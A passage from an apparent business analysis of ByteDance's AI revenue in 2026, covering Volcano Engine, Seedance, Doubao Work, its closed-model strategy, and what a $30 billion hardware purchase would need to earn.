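Volcano Engine's many customers and large market share don't necessarily bring in much revenue. More than 1.1 million companies and individuals use its model service, and 200 companies, twice as many as six months earlier, each use over 1 trillion tokens a year, according to 证券时报's *Token调用量突破一百八十万亿 豆包大模型跨越“质变点”*. At the average price, a trillion tokens costs a company only about $290,000. Volcano Engine also led the market for AI in cars in the first half of 2026 with a 45% share, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026), but the whole market was 710 million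 yuan, so its share was worth about $47 million.

### Seedance

Seedance's revenue is disputed. China Entrepreneur reports that demand for Seedance 2.0 helped Volcano Engine earn ten times its full-year token revenue target in the first quarter alone. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, told reporters in June that all the circulating Seedance revenue figures were wrong and too high, according to DoNews' *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (2026). His correction is somewhat credible because executives rarely volunteer that a successful product earns less than people think.

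DoNews also quotes industry insiders who say Seedance has more than 80% of the video-generation market. Kuaishou's Kling earned over 850 million yuan in the second quarter. If Kling had all of the remaining 20%, Seedance would have earned at least 3.4 billion yuan that quarter, a rate of about $2 billion a year. That is half of ByteDance's reported model revenue, which seems high compared with the estimate for text. The 80% may refer only to China, or to the number of videos rather than revenue.

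Copyright could limit sales abroad. In March, ByteDance suspended the rollout of Seedance 2.0 after users made videos with recognisable characters and other protected material, according to Caixin Global. The next version, Seedance 2.5, generates up to 30 seconds of video at once and accepts 50 reference files. ByteDance planned to release it in July, too late to help first-half results.

### Doubao Work

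Doubao Work is an AI agent for office tasks that can operate the user's computer with permission. It works closely with Feishu, the workplace app that ByteDance sells abroad as Lark.

Reports disagree about when Doubao Work launched. 董 dates it to June, while Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* covered the launch on 25 August. *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026) reports that ByteDance's November announcement also gives August. The June date is probably that of the Doubao subscriptions, which also offer office tools to professionals.

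By 18 November, Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users and 2 billion yuan ($300 million) of annual recurring revenue from companies. This figure is the yearly value of current subscriptions, so ByteDance hadn't yet collected that much. 第一财经's *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据 AI办公进入实战期* (2026) attributes much of this early growth to the existing customers of Feishu, which had over 3 billion yuan of recurring revenue in 2025. If a company moved a 1-million-yuan contract from Feishu to Doubao Work, the new product would appear to grow while ByteDance earned nothing extra. How often this happened isn't public.

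Tencent's WorkBuddy seems to be ahead, with more than 10 million daily users and annualized revenue of over $500 million. Tencent based the revenue figure on a single week, so it is less reliable than one based on a month or quarter. The research firm Analysys (易观分析) surveyed 1,200 users of office agents and found that 55% had used WorkBuddy in the previous three months, the highest share for any product.

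ByteDance reorganised its staff around this market. On 30 July it moved Feishu's product team into Doubao, under Zhao Qi, and combined Feishu's sales and support staff with Volcano Engine, under Tan Dai. In August it began bringing in the teams behind its coding tool TRAE and its agent-building platform Coze. In a 15 September headline, 董 described the overhaul as a three-into-one merger of Doubao, Feishu and Volcano Engine. A customer could now buy the assistant, document software and computing from one sales team, but the merger makes each product's revenue harder to separate.

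### Closed models among open rivals

Most large Chinese developers let anyone download and run their models. Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek all released open models in 2026 that are close to the leading American models in coding and agent abilities and cost much less. ByteDance keeps most of its models closed, so businesses mainly have to use them through its cloud.

Keeping its models closed protects ByteDance's revenue. On OpenRouter, which directs requests to many models, outside companies handled about 75% of one day's use of Z.ai's open model GLM-5 in September and about 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, also an open model, according to EconoTimes. Z.ai and DeepSeek may have earned nothing from those requests. The disadvantage is that ByteDance has to compete with every company that can run a good open model cheaply.

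ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told an internal meeting in July that the company would not use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, even if it fell behind Chinese rivals for a while. Distilling an American model can let a developer copy some of its abilities without repeating all the research. Zhang's decision probably raises ByteDance's costs in the short run, because the company has to pay for more experiments of its own.

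In results that Volcano Engine published in June, Doubao 2.1 Pro roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal Bench, a test of engineering tasks done through typed commands. It scored 59.8 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, ahead of Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also had the top score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations. Before the release, China Entrepreneur had described Doubao as far behind Chinese rivals in coding and office work.

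Customers' choices since then suggest that the gap hasn't closed for every task. On 12 November, ByteDance added Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to Doubao Work, according to *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026). ByteDance would have had little reason to offer them if its own models suited everyone. It can still profit from them because each model uses up the customer's allowance at its own rate.

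### What a $30 billion purchase must earn

If ByteDance spent $30 billion on equipment that lasted five years and was worth nothing afterwards, it would need a surplus of $6 billion a year to break even. That surplus is what remains after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, but before depreciation.

Recovering the money would be a poor result, because ByteDance could have invested it elsewhere. To earn a 4.68% return, equal to the interest rate on its bank loan if the benchmark is 4%, ByteDance would need a surplus of $6.9 billion a year. A 10% return would require $7.9 billion a year. If the equipment is useful for only three years, ByteDance would need $10 billion a year just to recover the purchase price.

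The table shows how many subscribers would produce the lowest of these amounts, $6 billion (about 40 billion yuan). The share of each fee left after running costs isn't public, so the table uses an assumed 50%.

| Monthly price | Subscribers needed | Share of Doubao's September users |
|---|---:|---:|
| 68 yuan | 99 million | 24% |
| 200 yuan | 34 million | 8% |
| 500 yuan | 13 million | 3% |

Subscriptions alone are very unlikely to pay for the equipment. 虎嗅网's *豆包收费，别掉进Grok的坑里* (2026) calculates that Doubao would bring in nearly 3 billion yuan a year if 1% of its users subscribed. That is about 7% of the required surplus, before subtracting running costs.

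Model sales have a better chance. If half the revenue is again left over, ByteDance needs $12 billion of sales a year, three times July's rate. At 1.96 yuan per million tokens, that means selling 112 trillion tokens a day, about four times the estimated 26 trillion. Use of Doubao's models grew more than tenfold in a year, so a fourfold increase is plausible. But if competition halves the price and costs don't fall, the surplus disappears no matter how many tokens ByteDance sells.

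In advertising and shopping, raising $200 billion of revenue by only 3% would produce the same $6 billion, if the extra revenue cost almost nothing to earn. This is why the return in these businesses matters so much, although outsiders can't see it.

ByteDance also has to replace its equipment. If it spends $30 billion every year, by the fifth year it will own five years' worth of equipment and need a surplus of $30 billion a year. That would take a 15% improvement in advertising and shopping, or $60 billion of model sales. AI wouldn't have to earn the full amount, because some of the equipment would do other work.

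### Defending the business or overspending

Sacra's *Doubao Fuels ByteDance AI Buildout* presents the spending as an investment in ByteDance's next main source of profit. ByteDance already has hundreds of millions of users, so it can add AI to their searches, shopping and videos without finding new customers. The spending may also protect Douyin's existing sales. If people start asking an assistant what to buy, the assistant's owner can decide which shop they visit, and Douyin could lose sales to Alibaba even if its videos remain as popular as ever.

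Lv Qian, writing for Yicai Global, is more critical, arguing that Chinese technology companies paid heavily for consumers who soon left. Around the Chinese New Year holiday in February, Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan in cash and Alibaba ran a 3-billion-yuan promotion, while Doubao was the exclusive AI partner of the state broadcaster's holiday gala. Unlike a new social network user, who costs little to serve and makes the network more useful to others, a new chatbot user adds computing costs without the same benefit.

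Doubao kept more of its audience after the holiday campaigns than Lv's account suggests, though her point about costs is strong. Its daily users peaked at 145 million during the campaigns, and LatePost reported more than 200 million by June. The two figures may use different methods, but monthly users also kept rising after the campaigns.

Some prices have risen, which doesn't fit a simple price war either. Doubao 1.6, an earlier model, cost as little as 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens, according to Beijing Daily's *豆包拟推付费订阅服务 大模型将告别免费时代？* (2026). Doubao 2.1 Pro costs several times as much. Z.ai raised its prices three times in early 2026, by more than 60% in total. 黄青春 describes a split market in which developers cut prices for general-purpose models but charge more for those that can do difficult work.

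A DoNews column goes further than Lv and claims that ByteDance's cash flow couldn't support Doubao unless Doubao began to earn money. That is hard to believe, because the company's business probably generates about $48 billion of cash a year. More tellingly, the column also says that ByteDance began moving AI resources from consumer products to business customers in the spring, after senior executives visited Anthropic. ByteDance could afford to keep Doubao free, but its managers seem to have decided that additional spending would earn more elsewhere.
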